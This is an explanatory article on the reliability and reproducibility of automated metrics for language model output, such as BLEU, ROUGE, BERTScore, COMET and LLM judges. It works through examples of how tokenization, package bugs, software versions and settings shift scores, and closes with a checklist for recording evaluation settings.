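# Reliability and replication of automated metrics for language model output

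## What automated metrics measure and what makes a score reliable

An automated metric scores the quality of a text without a person reading it. Researchers and companies use such metrics to compare the output of language models, for example from two translation systems, or from the same chatbot before and after a change to its instructions. Asking people to judge the output is slow and expensive. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues complained that human evaluation could take months while developers changed their systems daily, and they proposed a metric that became the standard for machine translation.

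Automated metrics often give different scores when a measurement is repeated. Suppose a team scores a system's summaries at 7.4 out of 10 and a week later gets 6.7. The summaries may have become worse, or their quality may be the same and only the measurement has changed. To find out which, the team has to know how its metric turns a text into a number, because different kinds of metrics fail in different ways.

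### Exact match and word overlap

Most metrics compare the model's output with a human-written text called a reference. The crudest comparison is exact match. An output scores 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, and the score for a test set is the proportion of outputs that match. This works acceptably for questions with short answers, although "the city of Paris" scores 0 if the reference is "Paris".

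Word-overlap metrics give partial credit. They count the n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive words, that an output shares with a reference. BLEU measures precision: of the n-grams in the output, how many also occur in a reference? A plain count is easy to cheat. The output "the the the the the the the" has seven words, and every one of them occurs in the reference "The cat is on the mat". Papineni and colleagues therefore clip the count, so that a word earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. Here that is twice, and the precision drops from 7/7 to 2/7. Over a whole test set, the clipped precision for n-grams of length n is

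$$p_n = \frac{\text{clipped n-gram matches in all outputs}}{\text{n-grams in all outputs}}$$

and BLEU combines the precisions for several lengths:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

The usual choice is N = 4 with equal weights of 1/4, which makes the exponential term the geometric mean of the four precisions. The brevity penalty, BP, is included because a two-word output such as "of the" can have perfect precision and be worthless. Here c is the total length of the outputs and r is the total length of the references, using the reference closest in length when an output has several. If the outputs total 90 words and the references total 100, the penalty multiplies the score by about 0.89.

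If any of BLEU's four precisions is zero, their geometric mean is zero too, which happens often on a single sentence. Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole collections of text, where a zero is very rare, and warned that scores on individual sentences would often differ from human judgement.

In *ROUGE* (2004), Lin ran the comparison in the other direction, for summaries. ROUGE-N measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that turn up in the output:

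$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{S \in \text{references}} \sum_{g \in S} \text{Count}_{\text{match}}(g)}{\sum_{S \in \text{references}} \sum_{g \in S} \text{Count}(g)}$$

where g runs over the n-grams of each reference S. A long output can collect high recall by including everything, so there is also a version that balances recall R against precision P. With equal weight on both, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it out, this is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). Software packages differ in which version they report and in how they split text into words, and the same texts can get different scores for that reason alone.

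Counting n-grams only partly captures word order. Lin points out that "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score against the reference "police killed the gunman", because each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with it. Lin's remedy was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. ROUGE-L gives the first sentence 0.75 and the second 0.50.

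Scoring three outputs against a single reference, "The committee rejected the proposal", is enough to show the main weakness of this whole family of metrics.

| Output | Exact match | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | BLEU (N = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel turned down the plan | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| The committee accepted the proposal | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The committee rejected the plan | 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

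Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the proposal". The paraphrase "The panel turned down the plan" shares only the two occurrences of "the" with it, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 2/5, its precision 2/6 and its F1 0.36. "The committee accepted the proposal" means the opposite of the reference but has an F1 of 0.80, because its recall and precision are both 4/5. "The committee rejected the plan", which keeps the meaning, also gets 0.80. Unsmoothed BLEU is zero for both the paraphrase and the sentence with the opposite meaning, since neither shares a three-word sequence with the reference.

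### Learned metrics and LLM judges

Learned metrics use a trained neural network to score text and aim to match meanings instead of spellings. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a metric of the same name, which uses the language model BERT or a relative of it to turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The metric then computes the cosine similarity between every token in the output and every token in the reference. Recall is the average similarity between each reference token and its closest match in the output. Precision is the average similarity between each output token and its closest match in the reference. F1 combines the two as before. Two tokens can have the same closest match.

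Zhang and colleagues wanted a metric that recognizes paraphrases. With the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". In the committee example, their metric can match "panel" with "committee" and "plan" with "proposal".

BERTScore can also match "accepted" with "rejected", because opposites appear in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) includes a translation that has "anger" where the reference has "happiness" but still gets a BERTScore of 0.85. In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), 0.85 was also the average BERTScore for translations with one error that reversed the sentiment.

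How bad a score of 0.85 is depends on the scale. Cosine similarity can run from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore stays within a much narrower range in practice. They propose rescaling it as (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. If b were 0.80, a raw 0.85 would become 0.25. Comparing how different alterations to a sentence affect the score gives better evidence, because the comparison doesn't depend on the scale. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reports earlier tests of BERTScore and a similar metric, BLEURT, in which negated sentences kept relatively high scores while other alterations brought scores down.

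BERTScore uses a network trained on general text, without any quality ratings. COMET and BLEURT add training on human ratings to predict a score. Zhang and colleagues were wary of this approach because a metric fitted to one set of ratings may do badly on new kinds of text.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to assess text. A pointwise judge scores one answer, such as by rating its coherence from 1 to 5, and a pairwise judge chooses the better of two answers. The prompt can specify the quality to assess, and the judge can work without a reference. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) suggests that LLM judges may reduce the problem with negation. However, the same judge can give the same text different scores.

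Researchers use these families of metrics side by side. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract evaluation methods from papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analysed 3,334 papers on text generation. About 95% used automated metrics of the older kinds. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when they overtook human evaluation at 43%. BLEU is still the most common metric in translation, followed by COMET. ROUGE and BERTScore are the most common in summarization, and question answering papers rely heavily on exact match. The figure for judges is probably more reliable than the one for automated metrics, because on a hand-checked sample the extraction agreed with human readers about the use of judges in 95% of papers and about the use of automated metrics in 75%. Much of that gap came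 from papers that the readers did not count as text generation. *References Matter* (2025) found ROUGE in 79% of recent summarization papers and BERTScore in 44%. In those papers, 66% of the uses of LLM judges had no reference.

### Reliability, validity and generality

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when what it measures has not changed. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is said to measure. Many papers do not say what that quality is. Yang and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand and found that only 21–36% of metric mentions stated what the metric was supposed to capture. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) found no stated reason for the choice of metric in 77% of 634 uses. Nobody can check whether a score of 0.80 is valid without first deciding whether it stands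 for fluency, accuracy or resemblance to a reference.

Automated metrics usually measure how closely an output resembles a reference, but resemblance is a poor stand-in for quality. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) calls it a red herring, citing work in which a system's ability to produce human-like descriptions may have had nothing to do with how well people performed a task using them.

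Generality is the range of tasks, systems and languages over which a metric stays valid. Most metrics were first validated on a narrow range of data. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reports that BLEU was first validated on Chinese-to-English translation and ROUGE on three years of data from a summarization competition. It also cites later studies in which different versions of ROUGE tracked human judgement best. These were ROUGE-4 on one set of news summaries, ROUGE-3 on summaries of scientific articles and ROUGE-1 on another dataset.

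Reproducing a result means getting the same number from the same texts and settings, while replicating it means reaching the same finding with new texts, references, judges or data.

A metric can have one of these properties and lack the rest. For example, a judge that gave every output a 7 would be perfectly reliable but would measure nothing. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the LLM judge gave all 15 model-written solutions the same score on part of its marking scheme, so the correlation with human graders was undefined.

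An unreliable metric can be valid only on average. For example, a judge's scores might vary by two points from run to run, while their average over fifty runs agrees closely with expert opinion. The average is then informative, but any single score is close to useless. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) brought the theory of educational testing to this field in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. They note that random error limits how strongly a metric can correlate with human ratings, so someone who tests single runs will underestimate the judge's validity.

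A metric can be valid for one task without being general. For example, its scores may agree closely with human judgments of translation but hardly at all with those of dialogue. A general metric must by definition have some validity, but that validity may be weak on every task.

A score can also be reproducible when the finding based on it does not replicate, or the reverse. A script that computes ROUGE may return 0.412 on every run, but using a second set of references may reverse the ranking of the two systems being compared. A judge may score the same text 7.4 today and 7.1 tomorrow but still rank system A above system B on every new batch of texts, so the finding replicates even though the exact score cannot be reproduced.

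### Rank correlation and Cohen's kappa

To test validity, researchers usually compare a metric's scores with human ratings. The two are rarely on the same scale, so researchers often compare rankings. For example, if people rate four systems and a metric scores them too, researchers can check whether the ratings and scores put the systems in the same order.

| System | Human rating (1–5) | Metric score | Human rank | Metric rank |
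|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 0.41 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4.1 | 0.44 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.35 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2.2 | 0.12 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's correlation uses the difference d between each item's two ranks. With n items and no ties, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Here the squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. Kendall's tau uses pairs of items, and four systems make six pairs. The metric orders five of them as people do and one (A against B) the opposite way, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Both statistics run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. The more familiar Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line, which gives 0.90 for these four systems. "The correlation with human judgement" can therefore be 0.67, 0.80 or 0.90 on the same data, so a figure is hard to use if its statistic isn't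 named.

Xiao and colleagues compared automated scores with expert ratings for 17 summarization systems. One of their metrics was G-Eval, an LLM judge, prompted to rate coherence. Its scores had a tau of 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings and 0.75 with both their fluency and relevance ratings. This is weak evidence that the judge measures the wrong quality, because 17 systems make 136 pairs and, ignoring ties, the gap between 0.65 and 0.75 amounts to about seven pairs ordered differently. The safer reading is that the judge does not separate coherence from other qualities. The experts had some trouble with that too, since their ratings of coherence and relevance were closely correlated.

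A constant error does not affect a rank correlation. If the metric scored every system 0.2 too high, the ranks and all the statistics above would stay the same.

Where the verdicts are categories, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the obvious measure is the share on which judge and person agree. It flatters the judge when one category is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

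where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if each rater kept to their own overall rates but handed out verdicts at random. Say a person and an LLM judge each accept 50 of 100 answers and agree on 84. Chance alone would give 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.34/0.50 = 0.68. Now say the answers are mostly good, each rater accepts 90, and they again agree on 84. Chance would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.02/0.18 = 0.11. The judge in that second batch has shown almost no ability to pick out the answers that a person would reject, although 84% agreement looks identical on paper. According to *Order in the Evaluation Court*, an earlier version of the survey by Yang and colleagues, papers that compare LLM judges with people report Spearman and Pearson correlations most often, and Cohen's kappa less often than raw agreement.

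### What a changed score can show

The theory of testing that Xiao and colleagues borrow treats an observed score as a true value plus error, and distinguishes two sources of error. Written out for a text, this is

$$X = Q + S + E$$

where X is the score, Q the quality of the text, S the systematic error and E the random error. Random error varies from one measurement to the next and averages out to zero over many of them. It damages reliability. Systematic error persists, and damages validity. If a summary deserves 6, a judge that is fond of long answers may add a steady 1, and two runs with random errors of +0.4 and −0.3 then give 7.4 and 6.7. Fifty runs will average close to 7. No number of runs will bring the average to 6.

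Papineni and colleagues argued that systematic error might not matter when comparing systems. BLEU unfairly penalizes fluent phrases that differ from the references, but it treats all systems alike, and if the references include several translators' styles, the unfairness should cancel out in the comparison. This holds as long as the systematic error, S, is about the same for every system. A system that paraphrases more than the others will lose points across many sentences, and a larger test set will make its biased score more precise without correcting the bias.

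For two measurements the model gives

$$X_2 - X_1 = (Q_2 - Q_1) + (S_2 - S_1) + (E_2 - E_1)$$

If the text is the same both times, its quality is the same, so the first bracket is zero and any change in the score comes from the other two. The change is then due to the metric, which here means everything used in scoring: the software, the reference, the judge model and its instructions. A deterministic metric such as ROUGE-1 also has no random error on a fixed text, so a changed score means that somebody changed the reference, the software or a setting. An LLM judge may give a different score just because it was run again.

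The inference holds only if the standard of quality has not changed. The same answer, "The committee has not voted yet," may be correct on Monday and wrong on Wednesday if the committee votes on Tuesday.

If the system generated new text for the second measurement, the argument breaks down, because one equation now has three unknowns. A fall of 0.7 could mean that the summaries are 0.7 worse and the judge's errors stayed the same. It could also mean that the summaries are equally good and random variation in the judge lowered the score. The summaries could even be 0.3 better if the errors shifted by −1.0. Such a shift can happen without any change to the metric, since this judge favors longer summaries and the new ones may be shorter. The two scores alone are not enough to tell which of these happened.

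A score can stay the same even when the meaning of the output changes. If a system wrote "The committee rejected the plan" last week and "The committee accepted the proposal" this week, both sentences can have a ROUGE-1 of 0.80 against the same reference. A team that kept last week's text can compare the two sentences and score the old one again.

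## Recomputing a score from the same text

A team whose scores are inconsistent from month to month should start by scoring the old text again. A fixed calculation such as BLEU or ROUGE should give the same score as before. If it doesn't, the team has to find what changed in the scoring before it can compare last month's system with this month's.

To reproduce a score from the same text, both runs must use the same version of the same software package, not just a metric of the same name. They must also split the text into tokens the same way, treat capital letters the same way and apply the same stemming, which reduces both "rejected" and "rejecting" to "reject". The references and the version of the test set must match too. A learned metric also needs the same underlying neural network. An LLM judge needs the same model, which may be impossible if the provider has retired it.

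The text may also have changed without anyone noticing. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) replaced the last sentence of a system's Japanese-to-English translation of a test set with a single token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7. (Researchers usually multiply BLEU and ROUGE by 100, so 25.5 means 0.255.) A fault in one line of a file can therefore look like a steep decline in quality. Replacing the same sentence with an empty line left the score at 25.5, so a matching score does not prove the text is the same. A checksum, a short code computed from the contents of a file, is a better test because changing even one character changes the code.

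### Settings that change BLEU

Tokenization causes the most trouble with BLEU. Suppose the output is "The committee rejected the plan." and the reference is "The committee rejected the proposal.", this time with their full stops. If the software splits text only at spaces, "plan." and "proposal." are single tokens, the four precisions are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and BLEU is 0.67. If it also splits off the full stops, each sentence has six tokens. The full stops match, which raises the single-token precision to 5/6. The longer sequences that end in a full stop also contain "plan", so they do not match, and the other precisions fall to 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3. BLEU falls to 0.54.

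Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured the effect on real translations, using test material from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that publishes test sets and compares systems on them. Post processed one 2017 system's output and the reference translations in several ways that researchers use, or could use by accident.

| Processing of output and references | German to English | English to Finnish | English to Russian |
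|---|---|---|---|
| Common external tokenizer | 31.2 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| The same, with compounds split | 31.7 | 22.6 | 33.3 |
| The same tokenizer, with rare words replaced by one placeholder | 31.4 | 25.4 | 33.8 |
| WMT's own tokenization | 33.0 | 22.0 | 32.0 |
| WMT's own tokenization, ignoring case | 34.2 | 22.4 | 32.8 |

For German to English, tokenization alone moved the score from 31.2 to 33.0. That difference is larger than many of the improvements that papers report. WMT's tokenization raised the German-English score but lowered the English-Russian one, so adding a constant can't convert one kind of BLEU into another. The placeholder row shows the effect of replacing rare words with a placeholder in the system's data and then, by mistake, in the references too. Two different rare words then count as a match, and the Finnish score rises by about three points. Post called this case hypothetical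 but admitted to a related mistake, in which an early research script processed the references and shifted scores by half a point.

The number of references also affects the score, because BLEU gives credit for an n-gram that occurs in any of them. The same system's English-Finnish output scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Swapping one reference for another changes the score too. Test sets with the same name can also differ. The 2014 English-German test set has two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, and Post notes that many papers do not specify which they used.

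Packages also differ in how they combine results across sentences. Papineni and colleagues' method adds up the matches over the whole collection before computing the precisions, but some packages compute BLEU for each sentence and then average. Suppose the two outputs in a collection are "The committee accepted the proposal" and "The committee rejected the plan", and the reference for both is "The committee rejected the proposal". Their separate scores are 0 and 0.67, which average 0.33. Adding up the matches first gives precisions of 8/10, 5/8, 2/6 and 1/4, and a BLEU of 0.45. Packages that average sentence scores usually avoid zeros by smoothing, which adds a small amount to the counts, and there are several formulas for that too.

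Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues (2020), in *Code to Comment "Translation"*, ran seven versions of BLEU on the same 5,000 pairs of code comments. The three versions that add up matches over the whole collection gave scores from 24.6 to 24.8, while the four that average sentence scores gave 21.2 to 23.5. Most of the disagreement therefore came from averaging and the smoothing that goes with it.

Few readers could tell which version a paper had used. Post tried to identify it for seven influential translation papers and could not for four, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

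### SacreBLEU and what it cannot fix

Post's solution, a package called SacreBLEU, takes these choices away from the user. It downloads the official references, takes the system's output as untokenized text, and tokenizes both the way WMT does. Post borrowed the idea from research on parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, where a shared scoring program had kept results comparable for decades. SacreBLEU prints a signature with each score, a line of short codes that records the settings.

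In Post's example, the first codes show that scoring was case-sensitive (c.mixed), that the translation ran from English to German (l.en-de), and that there was one reference (#.1). The rest give the type of smoothing (s.exp, for exponential), the test set (t.wmt14), the tokenization (tok.13a, the WMT standard), and the package version (v.1.2.10). The longer version of the 2014 test set has its own name, wmt14/full, so the signature also shows which version was used. If two signatures differ in a single field, a reader can see why the scores might not match.

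SacreBLEU does not prevent people from altering the text before they score it. Marie and colleagues used it to score several processed copies of one Chinese-to-English output, with the references processed identically. The untouched text scored 36.6. Lowercasing raised the score to 38.2, and standardizing the punctuation and tokenizing aggressively raised it to 39.5. Under the same aggressive tokenization, chrF rose only from 0.653 to 0.659, because it counts shared sequences of characters and so depends much less on where words begin and end.

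An audit covered 769 papers on machine translation from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 98.8% reported BLEU, and 74.3% used no other metric and no human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers, some without using SacreBLEU. Papers that did use SacreBLEU often left out the signature. In those two years, 38 papers (17.4%) combined every bad practice in the audit: they relied only on BLEU, copied some scores, did not use SacreBLEU, ran no statistical significance test and compared systems that had used different data.

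These counts are approximate. The auditors recorded "no" if a paper did not mention SacreBLEU, which may undercount its use, but "yes" if a paper used it for even one score, which overstates how many comparisons were sound. The advice that follows from the audit does not depend on the exact percentages. A copied score is safe to compare only if both scores were demonstrably computed with the same settings, and it is better to obtain the other system's outputs and rescore them.

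### ROUGE and its packages

ROUGE has the same weakness, and there are more software packages to choose from. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) examined how much the settings affect the score, whether the packages compute it correctly, and how many papers report how they computed it.

Grusky tested the settings by scoring the same summaries under each one. The summaries came from Lead-3, a simple summarizer that copies the first three sentences of a news article.

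| Change to the scoring | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem the words | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Remove very common words such as "the" | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Ignore the boundaries between sentences | none | none | −11.17 |
| Report recall in place of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| For comparison: average gap between the top five models | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Stemming raises scores because it counts different forms of the same word as matches. In Lin's example, "police kill the gunman" shares three of the four words of "police killed the gunman". After stemming it shares all four, and its ROUGE-1 recall rises from 0.75 to 1. Grusky suspects that about half of published ROUGE scores include stemming. If so, a model scored with stemming could seem to beat one scored without it by three times the usual gap between leading models.

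In *CiteBench*, Funkquist, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022) rebuilt older systems that write citation sentences for scientific papers. When they switched from another ROUGE package to files2rouge, the systems' ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores rose by about three points. They traced the difference mainly to stemming, which files2rouge applies by default and the other package does not.

Even the same package can score the same text differently from one version to the next. According to Grusky, files2rouge had no stemming before October 2019. It then offered stemming as an option that was off by default, and from August 2020 the default was on. The published ROUGE scores for BART, a language model from that period, seem to have been computed without stemming. Someone who scores BART's summaries today with the package's default settings will get different numbers, and the command they type won't show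 that the stemming default has changed.

Grusky next tested 17 packages against Lin's original program, ROUGE-1.5.5, on about 13,000 summaries. Only one package matched both the original's score for every summary and its overall average. Of the other 16, some ran the original program on badly prepared text, and others were new programs that made mistakes in stemming or in calculating ROUGE-L.

The test counts how many scores differ, not by how much, so the scores from a package that fails may be off by a little or a lot. Without stemming, Google's widely used rouge-score package matched the original on every summary for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. With stemming, 14% of its ROUGE-1 scores differed. Its default ROUGE-L differed on 97% of summaries, but its rougeLSum option matched the original on all of them without stemming.

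However, the same package can give a slightly different average each time. It offers bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing many random samples from the set of scores, and Grusky found that the package did not fix the starting point of its random number generator. This adds random error to a bootstrapped average, even though ROUGE-1 has none on a single text.

One error affected most research on image captions. A package from Microsoft computes an F-score that favours recall over precision. The general formula is

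$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where P is precision and R is recall. Setting β to 1 gives the usual F1. Microsoft's package sets it to 1.2, and Grusky traced this to a programmer who had confused two parameters of the original program. With a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.50, F1 is 0.375 and the package's score is 0.393. Captions with higher recall than precision gain from the error, and those with lower recall lose. In Grusky's Lead-3 test, it added 1.33 points to ROUGE-1.

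Grusky used a faulty package to set a false record, to show how far such a package could mislead people. On a standard collection of news articles, Lead-3 has a ROUGE-1 of 40.34, and BRIO, the best model in the comparison, had 47.78. Grusky rescored the Lead-3 summaries with a popular package that has a bug that makes it treat every character as a word, and their ROUGE-1 rose to 73.89. For example, "plan" and "proposal" are different words, but they share the letters p, l and a, so comparing them by character gives a precision of 3/4, a recall of 3/8 and an F1 of 0.50. Any two English texts of similar length will share most of their letters, so the bug gives almost every summary a very high score.

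### How many ROUGE scores are reproducible

Grusky's third question was how many papers give enough detail for someone else to recompute their scores. Of 2,834 papers with ROUGE scores, 35% cited a ROUGE package and 5% listed the parameters. Of the packages cited, 76% had errors. Grusky estimates that more than 2,000 papers used faulty packages, which assumes that papers that didn't cite a package used faulty ones as often as papers that did.

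The paper's best-known finding is that only 20% of ROUGE evaluations are reproducible. Grusky counted a paper as reproducible if it named its package and parameters, named a package that has no parameters to set, or came with code for the complete ROUGE evaluation. Grusky found 568 such papers. The paper compares the 20% with results from other sciences, including 39% for 100 psychology studies and 61% for 18 economics studies.

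That comparison is loose. The psychologists and economists repeated experiments with new participants to see whether the original effect came back. The 20% is the share of papers that Grusky found to have adequate documentation, without running their code or recomputing their scores. The share of scores that someone could reproduce may be higher, because a reader can try common settings until one fits or write to the researchers, and because the database Grusky used to find code did not cover every paper. It may be lower, since a paper can name its package and parameters without publishing the summaries it scored. Microsoft's caption package has no parameters, so a paper that cites it counts as reproducible even though its scores are wrong.

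ROUGE scores should be much easier to reproduce than psychology experiments. Repeating an experiment requires new participants, who may behave differently, whereas recomputing ROUGE means running a fixed formula on a saved file. A field that documents only one in five of these calculations is therefore doing badly, whatever the figure for psychology.

Aumiller, Fan and Gertz (2023), in *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization*, ran five publicly available German summarizers and compared their scores with those the developers had reported. Only one came within 0.5 ROUGE points of its reported score. The others ranged from 5 points worse to 3 points better. Five models are a small sample, and this was a harder test than rescoring saved text because it required generating the summaries again. Some of the gaps may come from the summaries and some from the scoring. Aumiller and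 colleagues point to missing documentation, especially of how developers had filtered their data.

Filtering the test set can change a score more than any setting in the scoring software. The most popular German test set, from the MLSUM collection, contained many "summaries" that were passages copied from the article. When Aumiller and colleagues removed these and other faulty examples, some models' scores fell by more than 20 ROUGE-1 points. If a record gives only the test set's name, readers can't tell whether someone filtered it.

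### COMET's versions and settings

Learned metrics have two additional settings, the neural network that produces the score and the software that runs it. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scored one translation system's output with the same COMET network under an old and a new version of COMET's software.

| Direction | Version 1.1.2 | Version 2.2.2 |
|---|---|---|
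| English to German | 0.796 | 0.837 |
| English to Chinese | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| German to English | 0.851 | 0.855 |
| Chinese to English | 0.795 | 0.803 |

The newer software raised the English-German score by 0.041 and lowered the English-Chinese score by 0.049. A user can end up with the old version by accident. On Python 3.7, a discontinued release, the command for installing the latest COMET package installs version 1.1.2. The record should therefore state the version the computer used, which may differ from the one requested.

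Zouhar and colleagues also varied the numerical precision, which is how many bits the computer uses for each number in the network. Going from 32 bits to 16 made no meaningful difference. Going down to 8-bit integers raised the average English-German score from 0.822 to 0.852, but made COMET much worse at ranking systems. It put 88.5% of pairs of systems in the same order as human raters at 32 bits and only 38.5% at 8 bits, which is below the 50% expected by chance. Anyone who looked only at the average score would have thought that the translations had improved. The choice of processor and the number of sentences scored at once had mostly negligible effects, so a mismatch in those is unlikely to explain a large gap.

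The scoring script also needs a rule for empty translations. A word-overlap metric gives them zero, but COMET gave empty lines an average of 0.335 for English to German, when the real system scored 0.837. Suppose 50 of 1,000 translations are empty and the other 950 average 0.837. The overall score is 0.812 if COMET scores the empty lines and they average 0.335, 0.795 if the script sets them to zero, and 0.837 if it skips them. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting them to zero, and doing the same for output in the wrong language, which COMET can also score too highly. When they replaced a system's Russian translations with its Ukrainian ones, the score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797.

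Following SacreBLEU, Zouhar and colleagues released a tool called sacreCOMET, which prints a signature with the versions of Python and COMET, the numerical precision and the name of the network. The name is essential because the many COMET networks give different scores. They found that 50 of 417 papers (12%) that reported COMET scores between 2021 and 2024 did not specify which network was used.

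### Values, findings and conclusions

When researchers propose a learned metric, they support it by reporting its correlation with human ratings, and these correlations can also fail to reproduce. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, tried to recompute them for four metrics that use BERT or similar networks and ran into problems with three.

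BERTScore was the exception, with most of its recomputed correlations on 2018 WMT data within about 0.001 of the published ones and the largest gap around 0.003. The evaluation script gave slightly different averages from run to run, so an exact match could not be expected.

Chen and colleagues distinguish between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion, and their results for MoverScore show why this is useful. MoverScore uses BERT's embeddings, as BERTScore does, but matches the words of two texts by a more elaborate method. Its developers had reported an average correlation of 0.743 with human ratings on translations into English. Chen and colleagues got 0.737. Five of the seven language pairs matched exactly, and the shortfall came from Finnish and Latvian. The developers explained that they had prepared the text differently for those two languages, which was not apparent from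 their paper or code. The value did not reproduce, but the finding did, because MoverScore still had a higher correlation than BERTScore, which had 0.718.

The conclusion that MoverScore's way of matching words is better did not hold up. MoverScore had been using a version of BERT with extra training, and when Chen and colleagues gave both metrics the same version, each had an average correlation of 0.718.

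BaryScore, a later metric, had a different problem. Its developers reported that it clearly beat MoverScore. The table gives both metrics' average correlations with human ratings on two years of WMT data.

| Metric | 2015, published | 2015, recomputed | 2016, published | 2016, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaryScore | 0.773 | 0.764 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| MoverScore | 0.704 | 0.760 | 0.657 | 0.720 |
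| BaryScore's lead | 0.069 | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.000 |

BaryScore's own values barely changed when recomputed, but its lead disappeared because the published figures for MoverScore were too low. A researcher who checked only the new metric would have missed this. With the ordinary version of BERT, BaryScore had the highest correlation of the three metrics on six of ten language pairs, so it is not necessarily the weaker metric.

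A score can be reproduced exactly and still be wrong if the recomputation repeats a mistake in the original. Chen and colleagues exactly reproduced the published values for SentSim, a metric that needs no reference, but the code had read the wrong column of a data file. It compared SentSim with the translation system's own estimates of how probable its output was instead of with human ratings. Once they fixed this, the English-German correlation fell from 0.484 to 0.062. The average over seven language pairs fell only from 0.498 to 0.454, since some pairs improved, but this put SentSim behind the older methods it had seemed to beat.

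Chen and colleagues then deliberately varied how they prepared the text. One setting, IDF weighting, gives rare words more weight. The metric calculates rarity from a whole collection of texts, so the same sentence can get a different score in another test set, or when only part of the original set is scored. Turning the weighting off usually changed MoverScore's correlation with human ratings by less than 5%, but on one set of German-English translations the correlation dropped by more than 35%. In most cases, the choice of which common words to ignore had a larger effect. These effects also varied by language, and the best settings for English were seldom the best for other languages.

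### Recent audits of reporting

It is hard to tell whether reporting has improved. A larger share of papers named their COMET network (88%) than cited a ROUGE package (35%), but the network is only one of several settings. Zouhar and colleagues did not count how many papers gave the software version, although changing it moved their scores by up to 0.049.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) suggests that newer kinds of tests also have this problem. This audit scores papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their evaluation methods. Papers on tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, averaged 0.38, while those on older kinds of tests averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers fully specified its testing software, mainly because they identified it by a label that the software's owners can later move to a different version. This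 creates the same problem as the changing default in files2rouge. The audit is weak evidence about BLEU or ROUGE, since it covers few papers and no text metrics, and its authors are unsure that they chose the right criteria.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI test results, includes an automatic check for reproducibility. It flags a result if the record lacks the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, or the maximum output length. Both are needed to regenerate a text or rerun an LLM judge, but they are far from sufficient, because a result could pass the check without naming the scoring package or its version.

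### A checklist and a worked record

Before blaming the text for a changed score, a team can go through these points:

- Compare checksums of the old and new files of outputs, and do the same for the references.
- Confirm the version of the test set, the number of examples and any filtering.
- Look up the version of the scoring package that is installed on the computer.
- Write down every setting, including the defaults: tokenization, letter case, stemming, ignored words, sentence boundaries, smoothing, the type of F-score and the method of averaging.
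- For a learned metric, add the name of the network, the numerical precision, the source of any word weights and the treatment of empty outputs.
- For an LLM judge, add the exact model version, the full prompt, the temperature and the maximum length of the output.
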